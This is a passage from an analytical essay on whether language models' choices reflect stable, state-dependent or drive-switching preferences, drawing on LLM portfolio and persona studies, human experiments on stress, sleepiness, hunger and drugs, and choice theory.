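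Wang, Yao and colleagues conclude that personas affect a model's preferences but not its rationality. This is the hardest result so far to reconcile with the stable view, because it shows that a model's choices can change while its CCEI stays the same. It does not refute the view, though, because the CCEI scores and the changed choices come from different sets of tasks, and GPT-3.5's fitted preferences in the budget tasks did not change with demographic labels at all.

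The shifts in the games also don't violate GARP. In the dictator game, giving away a dollar always costs a dollar, so every possible split lies on the same budget line, and GARP allows different choices from the same line as ties. Exposing a conflict requires varying the cost of giving, as the social budget tasks do. Wang, Yao and colleagues collected 25 such choices per run under each of the 14 personas but scored each persona separately. Pooling the choices across personas would directly test whether the model has one stable set of preferences, without new data.

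### Preferences inside a single answer

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios to choose between. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model had to reply with a single token, A or B. Every question went to the model in a separate session, so conversation history cannot explain the results.

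Before it writes a token, a model computes a score for every token it could write, called a logit. It then writes token i with a probability proportional to

exp(logit of i ÷ temperature).

The study proves that sampling a token is the same as adding random noise of a certain kind to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. This is a version of economists' random-utility model, with the logits as the utilities. Experimenters can read the logits of open-weight models directly, but the study had to estimate the preferences of the five proprietary models from repeated choices.

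This equivalence holds for any model that picks its words this way, so it cannot show that a preference is stable. Within one prompt, the logits always put the options in some order. The study therefore had to find out whether the orders from separate prompts fit together, and it used six diagnostics:

- Completeness requires the model to answer with one of the labels on offer.
- Reflexivity requires it to give A and B equal chances when both describe the same portfolio.
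- Monotonicity requires it to favour a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity requires that if it favours one portfolio over a second, and the second over a third, it also favours the first over the third.
- Continuity requires that when a portfolio worse than some reference gradually turns into a better one, the model passes through a point of indifference on the way.
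- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third one, worse than both, joins the menu.

All twelve models scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. Ten scored above 0.95 on completeness, and Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest, at 0.758. The table gives the other three scores and an estimate of each model's risk aversion, β.

| Developer | Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence | β |
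|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Google | Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
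| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |

A reflexivity score near 0 means the model almost always gives the same letter when the two portfolios are identical. An independence score of 0.5 corresponds to a worthless third option tripling the odds between the other two, or cutting them to a third.

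The stable view is compatible with many of these failures. A utility function has to rank the options correctly, and the study finds that the ranking is much more consistent than the strength of preference. In 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, position never decided the choice for any of the seven open-weight models. Position decided 14% of the comparisons in which a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of equal fitted utility. So position mattered most when the model had little reason to favour either option. The study removes this bias from most of its other measures by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

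To estimate β, the study assumes that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. All twelve estimates are positive, and for the open-weight models this one function explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit gaps.

The models differ enough to change which portfolio a client would own. A portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation has a higher V than one with 6% and 15% if β is below about 0.0054. The riskier portfolio therefore has the higher V at the β estimated for GPT-4o mini, and the safer one does at the β estimated for GPT-4o. The table better supports attributing a preference to each model than to each developer. The study describes risk aversion as varying across the major AI companies, but these two models come from the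 same company, and Google's models also differ from one another, as do Meta's.

A further experiment shows that a model's weights can encode a preference of this kind. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolio pairs not used in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The fine-tuned models also scored above 0.98 on reflexivity, so training could remove the position bias, at least in this model.

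The study reworded the prompt but did not induce different states in the models. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across wordings, while the original Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the most compact wording. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised some estimates and lowered others. Even without induced states, then, the evidence for stable preferences is much stronger for some models than for others.

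### Choosing a task and then doing it

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether a model's choices fit one ordering across a wider range of subjects than portfolios and points. The researchers described two outcomes at a time, asked models which they preferred, and fitted utility functions to the answers. The outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

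Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such answers are only stated preferences, since nothing happens to the model whichever outcome it names. Their own experiments made twenty models from ten providers carry out whatever they chose. There were three kinds of choice:

- a shorter or a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, or creative, such as inventing metaphors;
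- one of two questions to answer, most of them real questions from the website Quora;
- one of two work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

For the work assignments, the researchers cut each reply off after 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

The advantage of this over asking the model is debatable. Doing the task is a real consequence, but it gives the model a stake in the choice only if the model cares which task it does, and that is part of what the experiment is meant to establish. The design does at least rule out cases where the model names one task and does another.

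The models had clear and largely shared preferences. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, with output length held equal. They tended to choose questions that asked them to explain concepts and to avoid those that asked for ethical judgements or product recommendations. The gap between a model's most and least favoured types of question typically implied a 97% chance of choosing the favourite. The median correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for their rankings of question types and 0.53 for their rankings of the sectors that the work assignments came from.

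Wang, Lobanova and colleagues first let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model compose questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model ranked these questions above all the types that people had asked. The models' choices matched what they had written freely, which suggests that a preference can carry over from one setting to another. However, the models may have been responding to the fact that a language model, not a person, wrote these questions.

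Wang, Lobanova and colleagues measured coherence by counting cycles, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triplets, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. On the Quora questions, models that scored higher on an index of general capability produced cycles less often, with a correlation of −0.67.

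Position bias complicates this finding. The experiment randomized the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would cycle as often as one choosing at random, and several of the weaker models had strong position biases. When Wang, Lobanova and colleagues left out the models with the strongest biases, the correlation for the questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60, but the correlation for the work assignments weakened to −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. They prefer the unfiltered figures because a model that cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. The cause matters for the stable view, however, because a model with a sound ordering and a bias towards the first option is a better candidate for having stable preferences than a model with no ordering. Only the filtered figures come close to separating the two.

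Every model in this study made its choices in a neutral condition, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues describe no induced states in the earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues. Pairwise choices also have no prices, so they can be used to test for cycles but not to calculate a CCEI. The two studies add breadth because their orderings cover hundreds of unrelated options, and a simple rule for dividing points could not produce such orderings.

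### What the view predicts for pooled choices

If a model's calm and fearful choices both follow the same utility function, u(x), then D, the drop in CCEI from pooling them, should be no larger than the same-state baselines. Shuffling the state labels should also make no difference.

The view also predicts specific purchases. If the model ranks bundles by √x₁ + √x₂ and has 10 to spend, it should buy about (6.7, 1.7) at prices (1, 2) and about (1.7, 6.7) at prices (2, 1), however frightening the preceding passage was. GARP is a weaker test, since it allows ties on a budget line. If fear moves spending towards the first good on many budgets and the pooled choices still pass, a single function can fit them only if it is indifferent between the bundles bought in different states. One set of preferences would then still fit the data, but the view would lose most of its content, because the state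 would determine which of the tied bundles the model buys.

With pairwise choices, an experimenter can split a triplet across states. The model chooses between A and B when calm, between B and C when afraid, and between A and C when angry. If it has one ordering, these mixed triplets should produce no more cycles than triplets from a single state, apart from noise. In the portfolio task, the estimate of β should be the same in every state.

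If more capable models show fewer cycles because they settle on one ordering, then D should also shrink as capability increases. But a more capable model might instead act out each induced state more faithfully. Its scores within each state would then rise while its pooled score stayed low, and D would grow.

The fine-tuned Llama models would make a useful control, because the experimenter knows which preference they were trained to have. If inducing fear changes the estimate of β even in a model trained to keep it at 0.0045, training a model to have a preference is not enough to make that preference stable across states.

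## The view that one utility function varies with the state

People will usually pay more for a sandwich when they are hungry than just after lunch, and few people would call this incoherent. How much they value food depends on their hunger. The state-dependent view treats a language model in an induced state the same way. The model has one utility function, u(x, s), of the bundle x and its own state s. Fear changes how much weight the model gives each good, but the model chooses as coherently as before while the state lasts.

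The four purchases in the running example fit such a function:

u(x, s) = a(s) × log x₁ + (1 − a(s)) × log x₂,

where a(s), the weight on the first good, is 0.2 when the model is calm and 0.8 when it is afraid. Maximizing this function means spending the share a(s) of the budget on the first good, whatever the prices, which is what the model did in each state. Fear changes a single number, and the function explains all four choices. The pooled choices still violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.8, but GARP applied to pooled data tests for a function of the bundle alone.

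In its general form, the view is contradicted only by inconsistency within a state. By Afriat's theorem, choices from several states fit some u(x, s) exactly when the choices within each state satisfy GARP, because the analyst can build a separate function for each state and combine them into u(x, s). If the analyst can also define states freely, the view fits any data, because each choice can have its own state and a single choice cannot violate GARP. The experimenter therefore has to define the states before looking at the choices, and collect many choices in each.

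### Two meanings of "state"

Most of the human experiments on this question use the same task, in which a person divides tokens between two accounts, X and Y. A computer then draws one account, with equal chances, and pays out only the tokens in that one. Economists call the two possible draws "states of the world", but the s in u(x, s) refers to the condition of the person choosing, such as being sleepy or hungry.

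Economists also let utility depend on the state of the world, since an umbrella is worth more if it rains. Someone packing for a trip doesn't yet know the weather and can weigh an umbrella on a wet day against sunglasses on a dry one, so a single ranking covers both possibilities. But a model that has just read a frightening passage is already in the induced state, and the usual experiment tests only its choices in that state. Those choices don't show how it would trade a good received when calm for one received when afraid. Only choices made in advance, in one state about another, could show that.

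### Mood as a state variable

Benjamin Hermalin, an economist, and Alice Isen, a psychologist, gave this idea a formal version for affect, the psychologists' term for mood and feeling. In *A Model of the Effect of Affect on Economic Decision Making* (2008), a person's utility in each period depends on what the person does and on the mood they bring into the period. That mood depends in turn on how well the previous period went. In symbols,

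u_t = U(x_t, u_{t−1}),

where x_t is the decision in period t and u_{t−1} is the utility carried over from the period before.

Two people with the same function U can therefore choose differently because one has had a good morning and the other a bad one, without either making a mistake. A person who thinks ahead will also consider how today's decision will affect tomorrow's mood, and so tomorrow's preferences.

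This feedback is another reason to ask for each choice in a separate call. If a model makes fifty choices in one conversation, the outcome of each choice could change its state before the next one, and the label "fear" would then cover many different states.

### Tests on different people

The state-dependent view needs two findings about the same chooser. Consistency has to stay high in each state, and the choices have to shift between states. The human experiments differ in how much of this they could observe:

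| State | Comparison | Consistency test |
|---|---|---|
| Stress from cold water | Different people, assigned at random | One state per person |
| Sleepiness | Different people, assigned at random | One state per person |
| Alcohol | Different people, not assigned | One state per person |
| Hunger (2013) | Same people, hungry and fed | None |
| Hunger (2018) | Same people, hungry and fed | Each state separately |
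| Stress drugs | Same people, before and after | All states pooled |

In the token task, putting equal amounts in both accounts is the safe choice. Putting everything in the cheaper account has the highest average payoff but an even chance of paying nothing. A person's choices from fifty budgets at different prices therefore yield both a CCEI and a measure of how much risk the person accepts.

In June 2017, 100 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands did this task after holding a hand in water for up to 90 seconds. The water was ice-cold for 56 of them and pleasantly warm for the other 44. They waited twenty minutes before starting, because cortisol, the body's main stress hormone, takes that long to peak. Cortisol rose by 47% in the cold-water group and fell slightly in the other. The mean CCEI was 0.95 in the cold-water group and 0.94 in the warm-water group, a difference well within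 chance. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.64, so the task could reveal inconsistency.

A second experiment, in March 2019, had 104 new participants start the task straight after the water, to measure the immediate reaction to stress. The two groups were again equally consistent over all fifty choices, but the stressed group was more consistent in the first twenty.

These results show that choices can stay coherent under stress, but they don't favor the state-dependent view over the stable-preference view. In the first experiment, stressed people put 72% of their tokens in the cheaper account and the others put 70%, which is not a significant difference. If stress doesn't change what people choose, a function u(x) explains their choices as well as u(x, s) does.

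Sleepiness is a better case. Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014), in *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, used a questionnaire to find people who are most alert in either the morning or the evening. They randomly assigned each person to a session at 7:30 in the morning or 10 at night and did not let anyone switch. Some of the 202 participants were therefore tested at their better time of day and the rest at their worse one, and those tested at their worse time reported feeling sleepier.

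The two groups were about equally consistent across the fifty choices in the token task. In each group 13% satisfied GARP perfectly, and the CCEI was above 0.9 for 78% of the well-timed group and 83% of the mistimed group. The groups were also equally likely to make choices that added risk while lowering the average payoff. Both did so about a third of the time, and more often when the two prices were close and the mistake cost little. If sleepiness had just made people careless, the effect should have shown up in at least one of these measures.

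The mistimed group took more risk. Castillo and colleagues estimated certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a given gamble, so a higher one means a greater liking for risk. They derived these amounts directly from revealed preferences, without assuming a formula for utility, and found them 4.4 percentage points higher in the mistimed group. That group also moved its tokens further towards the cheaper account when prices were unequal. Castillo and colleagues conclude that sleepiness changed people's preferences but not their rationality, and they interpret this as evidence of state-dependent preferences.

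The evidence for a shift is weaker than the evidence for unchanged consistency. At more extreme prices, the difference in certainty equivalents was significant only in a one-sided test. Among people with a CCEI close to 1, the difference had the same direction but was no longer significant, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to the smaller sample. The mistimed group's allocations were also more spread out, but in Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie's 2017 journal version, *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences*, the p-value for this result is 0.062 once they control for sex and estimate the error by resampling.

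The journal version also reports a stricter test of whether the choices fit expected utility theory, which requires a person to value each possible payoff separately and average the values, weighted by their probabilities. The two groups again had similar mean scores, 0.891 and 0.876, but only two of the 202 people fit the theory perfectly. So the coherence that remains when people are sleepy is mostly the looser kind that GARP measures.

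*An Expected Utility Maximizer Walks into a Bar* (Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro, 2013) found a similar result for alcohol, but with a weaker design. People with high blood alcohol levels satisfied GARP about as well as sober people. However, the drinkers chose how much to drink, so if more careful choosers tend to drink more, or less, the comparison reflects that difference as well as the effect of the alcohol.

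None of these experiments can show whether one person's choices conflict across states, because each person made choices in only one state. Because people were assigned to states at random, the experiments do show that sleepiness changed the average, but pooling a sleepy person's choices with an alert person's would mix the effect of sleepiness with ordinary differences between people. This problem is easier to avoid with language models, because the experimenter can run the same weights in both states and compare each model with itself.

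### The same person, hungry and fed

Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, tested 55 people twice, once after at least four hours without food or drink and once straight after a full lunch. In each session, participants made 750 choices between a sure reward and a gamble, with money, snacks or water as the rewards. They then had to stay in the laboratory for two hours with only the food and water they had won.

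Averaged over all three rewards, people chose the gamble 49% of the time when hungry and 45% when fed. That small difference hid larger changes in opposite directions. Cautious people became bolder when hungry, and bold people became more cautious. The line that Levy and colleagues fitted to the data was

share of gambles when hungry = 0.26 + 0.51 × share of gambles when fed.

It predicts that a person who gambles 20% of the time when fed will gamble about 36% of the time when hungry, and that one who gambles 80% of the time when fed will drop to about 67%. Someone who gambles about 54% of the time when fed would not change.

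Levy and colleagues conclude that hunger moves people towards a common, moderately cautious attitude to risk. A pattern like this can arise by chance, because people with extreme scores in one session tend to score closer to the average in the next. But then the scores should be about equally spread out in both sessions, and they were significantly less spread out when people were hungry. People's choices were also no noisier when they were hungry.

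On the state-dependent view, this means that the same state can change u(x, s) differently for different choosers. An experimenter who averaged over several language models might find no effect of fear even though fear had made some of them bolder and others more cautious, so each model needs its own comparison.

The 2013 experiment did not test for GARP violations. Its participants chose gambles more often as the prize grew, which is sensible, but checking for that pattern is a much weaker test than looking for revealed-preference cycles.

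In a later hunger experiment, reported in *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* (2018), Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues analysed data from 46 people who came to the laboratory twice, a week apart, after fasting for twelve hours. They ate a breakfast of sandwiches before the tasks in one session and nothing in the other. In each session they completed the token task with fifty budgets, chose between sure rewards and gambles, and decided whether to accept offers in the ultimatum game.

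Hunger had no detectable effect on consistency. On an index where 0 means no violations, people averaged 0.05 when hungry and 0.07 when fed. Shabat-Simon and colleagues caution that participants were so consistent in both sessions that there was little room to see an improvement, and that a longer fast might have had an effect.

The evidence for changed preferences is harder to interpret. Being in the hungry session did not by itself make people gamble more. Shabat-Simon and colleagues found an effect only when they accounted for amylase, an enzyme in saliva that rises after eating, which they used as an objective measure of hunger. In the hungry session, people whose amylase rose less responded more strongly to a gamble's average payoff, which the researchers interpret as a greater willingness to take risks. People's own reports of hunger predicted none of the choices.

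This experiment has the same gap as the persona experiments by Wang, Yao and colleagues, because the evidence of changed preferences comes from one set of tasks and the consistency scores from another. But the same 46 people also made 100 token choices each, 50 while hungry and 50 while fed. Pooling each person's choices across the two states would directly test whether one function u(x) fits both.

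### One person's choices in a single dataset

Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025), in *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice*, set out to test whether a person's choices stay consistent when their internal state changes. They point out that earlier experiments on stress, alcohol and sleep could not test this because they measured consistency within one state.

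They gave 129 people one of four treatments:

- hydrocortisone, a synthetic form of cortisol;
- yohimbine, which increases the release of noradrenaline, another stress hormone;
- both drugs;
- a placebo.

Neither participants nor experimenters knew who had received which treatment. Earlier work had found that hydrocortisone made people more generous to those close to them and that yohimbine weakened this effect. Lüpken and colleagues therefore expected preferences to shift as the drugs took effect, which would lower pooled consistency.

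The participants divided sums of 5 to 20 euros between themselves and either their best friend or a stranger. The cost of giving varied so that their choices could violate GARP, and Lüpken and colleagues had run simulations to check that these budgets could reveal violations. The participants chose once before taking the pills and again 25, 60 and 190 minutes afterwards, making 80 choices for each recipient. The researchers left out the ten people who failed every attention check and, for each of the other 119, computed one CCEI per recipient from the choices in all four blocks.

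The drugs changed neither generosity nor consistency. For generosity, the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, was 3.9 against an overall effect and 11 against an effect that developed over time. By convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong.

The placebo group serves as a baseline, as two calm batches do in an experiment on a language model. It shows how much inconsistency appears over four blocks without a drug. The drug groups were no less consistent than the placebo group, so there is no sign that their preferences changed.

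But preferences turned out not to differ between the states in this test, so pooling the choices had no difference to expose. This is compatible with the view, which allows u(x, s) to be the same in two states and does not claim that every state changes every preference. The drugs may also have had little effect on how people felt. Hydrocortisone raised cortisol sharply, but the only clear effect on reported stress was in the yohimbine group, about an hour after the pills. Similarly, if steering a model does not change its choices, the vector may have failed to induce the intended state, and the experimenter should check this separately.

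The sleepiness experiment found a shift in preferences but could not pool one person's choices, while the stress-drug experiment pooled them but found no shift. The human evidence therefore supports each half of the state-dependent view separately, but includes no experiment that shows both in the same person.

### Contextual utility functions in AI agents

A related argument is that AI agents in general have a contextual utility function, u(x, c), where the context c can include what the agent observes, what it remembers and even the condition of its hardware. This contradicts an assumption behind many warnings that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, which is that it would pursue the same goals in every situation. An agent with many goals still has a fixed utility function if it ranks outcomes the same way in every context.

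If an agent can rank the outcomes in n ways and can be in k contexts, there are n^k possible patterns of preference, and only n of them keep the same ranking in every context. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways without ties. With three contexts, such as calm, fear and anger, there are 216 patterns, and only six of them, or 1 in 36, are fixed. With a realistic number of contexts, the share is practically zero. According to this argument, a new agent almost certainly has contextual preferences because training starts from random weights.

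Training for good performance would not necessarily remove preferences that change with the state. Suppose training rewards an agent for getting from A to D, and the best route runs through B and C. From the start, one agent wants to reach D and plans the route. Another wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both take the best route and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the planner. The two agents might behave very differently in a situation that training never covered.

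On this account, an agent can be fully rational even if its preferences change. Changing preferences are one kind of incoherence, and failing to act well on them is another. An agent might want ice cream, buy some, and then no longer want to eat it. Its preferences changed, but it acted well on each of them. Another agent might want ice cream and be able to get it, but fail because it reasons badly. Only the second agent is irrational, so an extremely intelligent agent could still want different things in different contexts.

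The counting step is weak because it treats every pattern as equally likely. A trained network tends to handle similar inputs in similar ways, which is why it can answer questions it has never seen. The count also implies that choices would violate GARP within a single state, because a new budget is a new context too, and nearly all the patterns counted would change the ranking from one budget to the next. GPT-4o's scores of 0.994 and above in the budget experiments contradict that prediction.

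The example of the two agents is more convincing. It shows that good performance doesn't require a fixed set of goals. But it establishes only that contextual preferences are possible, and the same behaviour could also come from an agent that plans for D.

The claim about rationality can also be disputed, because switching can lead to losses. In the running example, the trader from the money pump calculation could make 4 out of the 20 that the model spent on (2, 4) and (4, 2), because the model bought one bundle when calm and the other when afraid. A defender of contextual utility can correctly reply that the model did the best it could by its preferences at each moment, but a model that could foresee its own switches would have a reason to avoid the loss. Whether the model counts as irrational depends on whether one judges each choice by the preferences of the moment or judges all the choices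 together.

In an experiment, the contextual argument c must also be limited to the induced state and exclude the budget. If c included everything the agent observes, it would include the prices, and a utility function that can change freely with prices fits any dataset.

### What should happen when a model changes state

The view's firmest prediction is that a model will be highly consistent within each state. A frightened model should be about as consistent as a calm one, after allowing for noise. If fearful choices regularly contradict one another, no function u(x, fear) fits them, and fear has disrupted the model's choices rather than changed its preferences.

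Pooled choices may violate GARP. When the state changes the weights enough and the budgets cross in the right places, D, the drop in CCEI from pooling, should exceed both same-state baselines. Mixed triplets of pairwise choices, with each choice made in a different state, could also produce cycles even if triplets from one state do not. When the change is small, the pooled choices can still satisfy GARP, as they did for the model that moved from 40% to 60% on the first good at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1).

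Preferences should also return when the state returns. If the experimenter runs a calm batch, a fearful batch and then a second calm batch, the two calm batches should be about as consistent with each other as any two batches from one state. Different frightening passages should have similar effects. If each passage needs its own value of a(s), then s represents the passage rather than fear.

A fitted function can also predict purchases at new prices. With the weights from the running example, a budget of 10 and prices (1, 4), the model should buy (2, 2) when calm and (8, 0.5) when afraid. GARP alone would allow many other purchases on that budget, so these predictions test the function more strictly than another consistency score would. If the predictions fail but the choices in each state still satisfy GARP, the experimenter must reject the formula for u(x, s), though some other function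 of the bundle and the state will still fit.

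## The view that context switches between separate drives

On the drive-switching view, two separate motives produced the calm and fearful purchases, one for each passage, even though the function u(x, s) fits both sets. Each motive ranks bundles while it is active. But on this view nothing in the model compares a good received when calm with a good received when afraid, so there is no fact about how much of one the model would give up for the other.

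### Hunger, pain and craving

Psychological support for this view comes from *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996). Loewenstein attributed people's acting against their own interests, while fully aware that they are doing so, to visceral factors such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, emotions, physical pain and drug cravings. These factors feel good or, more often, bad in themselves, and they change how desirable other things are.

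The influence of a drive such as sleepiness depends on its intensity. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early. At a higher intensity, people start to struggle with themselves, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room so they have to get up to stop it. At the extreme, they stop deliberating. Loewenstein writes that "no one decides to fall asleep at the wheel, but many people do."

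As a visceral factor intensifies, it narrows attention. People become more selfish and will give up almost any amount of other goods for a little of the one they crave. They also become impatient for that good in particular, so a hungry person takes food now but probably chooses between money today and money later as anyone else would.

An experimenter could look for the same pattern in a language model by steering it with a fear vector at several strengths. If fear works like a visceral factor, spending should shift further towards safety as the vector gets stronger, while choices between goods unrelated to safety stay much the same. But Loewenstein defines visceral factors partly by how they feel, and a change in spending would not show that the model feels anything.

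One of Loewenstein's examples separates the effect of a state from the effect of time. Researchers asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth, and most preferred to avoid it. Most changed their minds once they were in labour and in pain. If people simply gave more weight to whatever was near in time, some of the women should have switched as the date approached, but none did before labour started.

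Loewenstein's own mathematics, however, keeps a single utility function. Total utility is

U = Σ u(x_t, a_t, t),

where the sum runs over times t, x_t is what the person consumes and a_t lists the levels of their visceral factors. This is a state-dependent utility function, and it even adds up utility across states. What brings the theory closer to drive switching is a distinction between two values of the same action: the value that a person's behaviour implies and the value that the person regards as being in their own interest. Loewenstein proposes that the gap between them widens as the visceral factor intensifies. The addict's choices follow the craving, while the addict's judgement still ranks the options the other way.

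A revealed-preference test observes only the choices. It would record the craving's ranking and miss the conflict.

### Explaining choices with several orderings

A theory with enough drives can explain any pattern of choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) worked out how many are enough. They consider a chooser who picks one option from every possible menu drawn from N options. A set of orderings of the options explains the choices if each chosen option is the best on its menu according to at least one ordering.

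Explaining a chooser's picks among N options never takes more than N − 1 orderings. Let b be the option chosen from the full menu. Each other option gets an ordering that puts it first and b second. If the chooser picks something other than b, the ordering with that option at the top explains the choice. If the chooser picks b from a smaller menu, at least one option is missing, and that option's ordering ranks b highest among those that remain.

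Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 orderings can explain falls to zero. They conclude that an explanation is more meaningful when it needs fewer orderings. Choices that fit a single ordering are rational in the ordinary sense, while N − 1 orderings explain nothing because they can fit any choices.

Two motives can leave quite different traces, depending on what triggers the switch. Adapting an example from the same paper, suppose someone scores three options on morality and on personal gain:

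| Option | Morality | Personal gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 9 |

A reluctant moralist takes the most moral option unless it yields a gain below 2, in which case it takes the most profitable one. A perfectionist takes the most moral option if it scores above 5 on morality, and otherwise takes the most profitable one.

| Menu | The reluctant moralist's choice | The perfectionist's choice |
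|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A |
| A, C | C | A |
| B, C | B | C |
| A, B, C | C | A |

The reluctant moralist picks B over C, but picks C when A is also on the menu. No single ordering allows this, because the best option on a large menu must also be best on any smaller menu that includes it. Two orderings, one by morality and one by gain, explain all four choices.

The perfectionist switches between the same two motives but always chooses according to the single ordering A, C, B, so perfectly consistent choices don't rule out separate motives.

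The number of orderings is also a poor count of motives. Some people always choose the second-cheapest wine on the list. Kalai and colleagues show that explaining this habit takes log₂ N orderings, rounded up, where N is the number of wines, so a list of eight would take three. Explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate takes more than 9,400 orderings when there are 10,000 candidates. A simpler explanation would be that two opposite motives act on the voter at once, but their method can't represent that because it applies a single ordering to each menu.

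### What a theory of drives has to forbid

Inducing the states makes the view easier to test. With three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice from the menus, and six of them fit a single ordering. If an analyst can freely choose which of two orderings applies to each menu, all 24 patterns fit. If the experimenter instead induces calm, fear and anger and allows one ordering in each state, only 216 of the 13,824 possible combined patterns fit, or 1 in 64.

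A state-dependent utility function allows the same 216 combinations of orderings, so passing this test would not favour separate drives over that view. The drive-switching view becomes more specific if it includes fewer drives than states. For example, fear and pain might both activate self-protection. With five states and three options, one ordering per state allows 7,776 combinations, but only 456 of them use no more than two different orderings. If a model's choices in five states repeatedly followed the same two orderings, two drives would be a natural explanation.

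Manzini and Mariotti (2015), in *State dependent choice*, restrict the theory in another way. In their model, a person looks for certain attributes in the available options, and their psychological state determines how urgent each attribute is. The model allows more patterns of choice than rational choice does, but it still limits which choices an observer could see. Manzini and Mariotti use simple versions of it to explain well-known anomalies in how much taxi drivers choose to work.

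Choosing by urgency can rule out some rankings, as a made-up example shows. A traveller has three routes: X is safe and cheap, Y is only cheap, and Z is only quick. The traveller compares them on the most urgent attribute first and uses the next most urgent to break ties. The traveller picks X when safety is most urgent and Z when speed is, but no order of urgency can put Y above X, because X is also cheap and is safe as well. Changes of state can therefore produce only three of the six possible rankings. A theory that gave each state an unrelated ordering would allow all six.

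An observer can't always know which state the chooser is in. *Moody Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2010), an earlier version of this work, examines whether anything can be predicted when mood is completely unpredictable. It presents two models in which choices from one menu still constrain choices from another. This matters for language models because a prompt meant to induce fear may not do so every time.

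Another approach gives motives a fixed order. In the simplest version of a model by Manzini and Mariotti, the chooser uses one criterion to cut every menu to a shortlist and a second to pick from it. An option chosen from each of two menus must then also be chosen when the menus are combined, since nothing on either menu could eliminate it or beat it. The reluctant moralist breaks this rule by choosing B over A and B over C, but C when all three are available. So a fixed sequence of two motives cannot explain those choices, although switching between the same two motives can.

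In the models in Petralia's doctoral thesis, the most noticeable items on a menu determine which preference ordering the chooser uses. Without further restrictions, this kind of model can explain any behaviour. It becomes testable when the items have a complete and consistent order of salience, and numerical estimates show that this version rules out most possible patterns of choice.

To test the drive-switching view, experimenters therefore need to specify before collecting data how many drives there are, which states activate each one, and what each drive favours. Otherwise, an analyst can always add another drive to fit the results.

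### One decision maker or several selves

Krügel and Uhl (2023) argue in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* that economists are too quick to treat a person with changing preferences as a single decision maker who has made a mistake. They retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who as a boy saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one fewer blanket. He woke up cold and swore to put it back, but by the next bedtime he was warm again and left it off.

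Economists have two standard explanations for why someone makes a plan and then abandons it. One is present bias, which treats the plan as the true preference and the later choice as a lapse. The other is that preferences depend on the state, so the later preference is the true one and the person failed to anticipate it when planning. Krügel and Uhl object that the same behaviour often fits both explanations, so an adviser can justify almost any intervention by picking the convenient one. They propose a third interpretation, in which the person has several selves with conflicting preferences and none of them is the true self.

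Their main example is a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some were hungry when they chose and others had just eaten, and the snack was due either when they were likely to be hungry or when they were not. On the day, the researchers pretended to have lost the list and let everyone choose again. People changed their choice more often if they had first chosen in a different state of hunger.

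The usual explanation is projection bias, which means that people expect their future tastes to resemble their current ones. In the standard formula, someone in state s₁ who is choosing for state s₂ predicts the utility

(1 − α) × u(x, s₂) + α × u(x, s₁),

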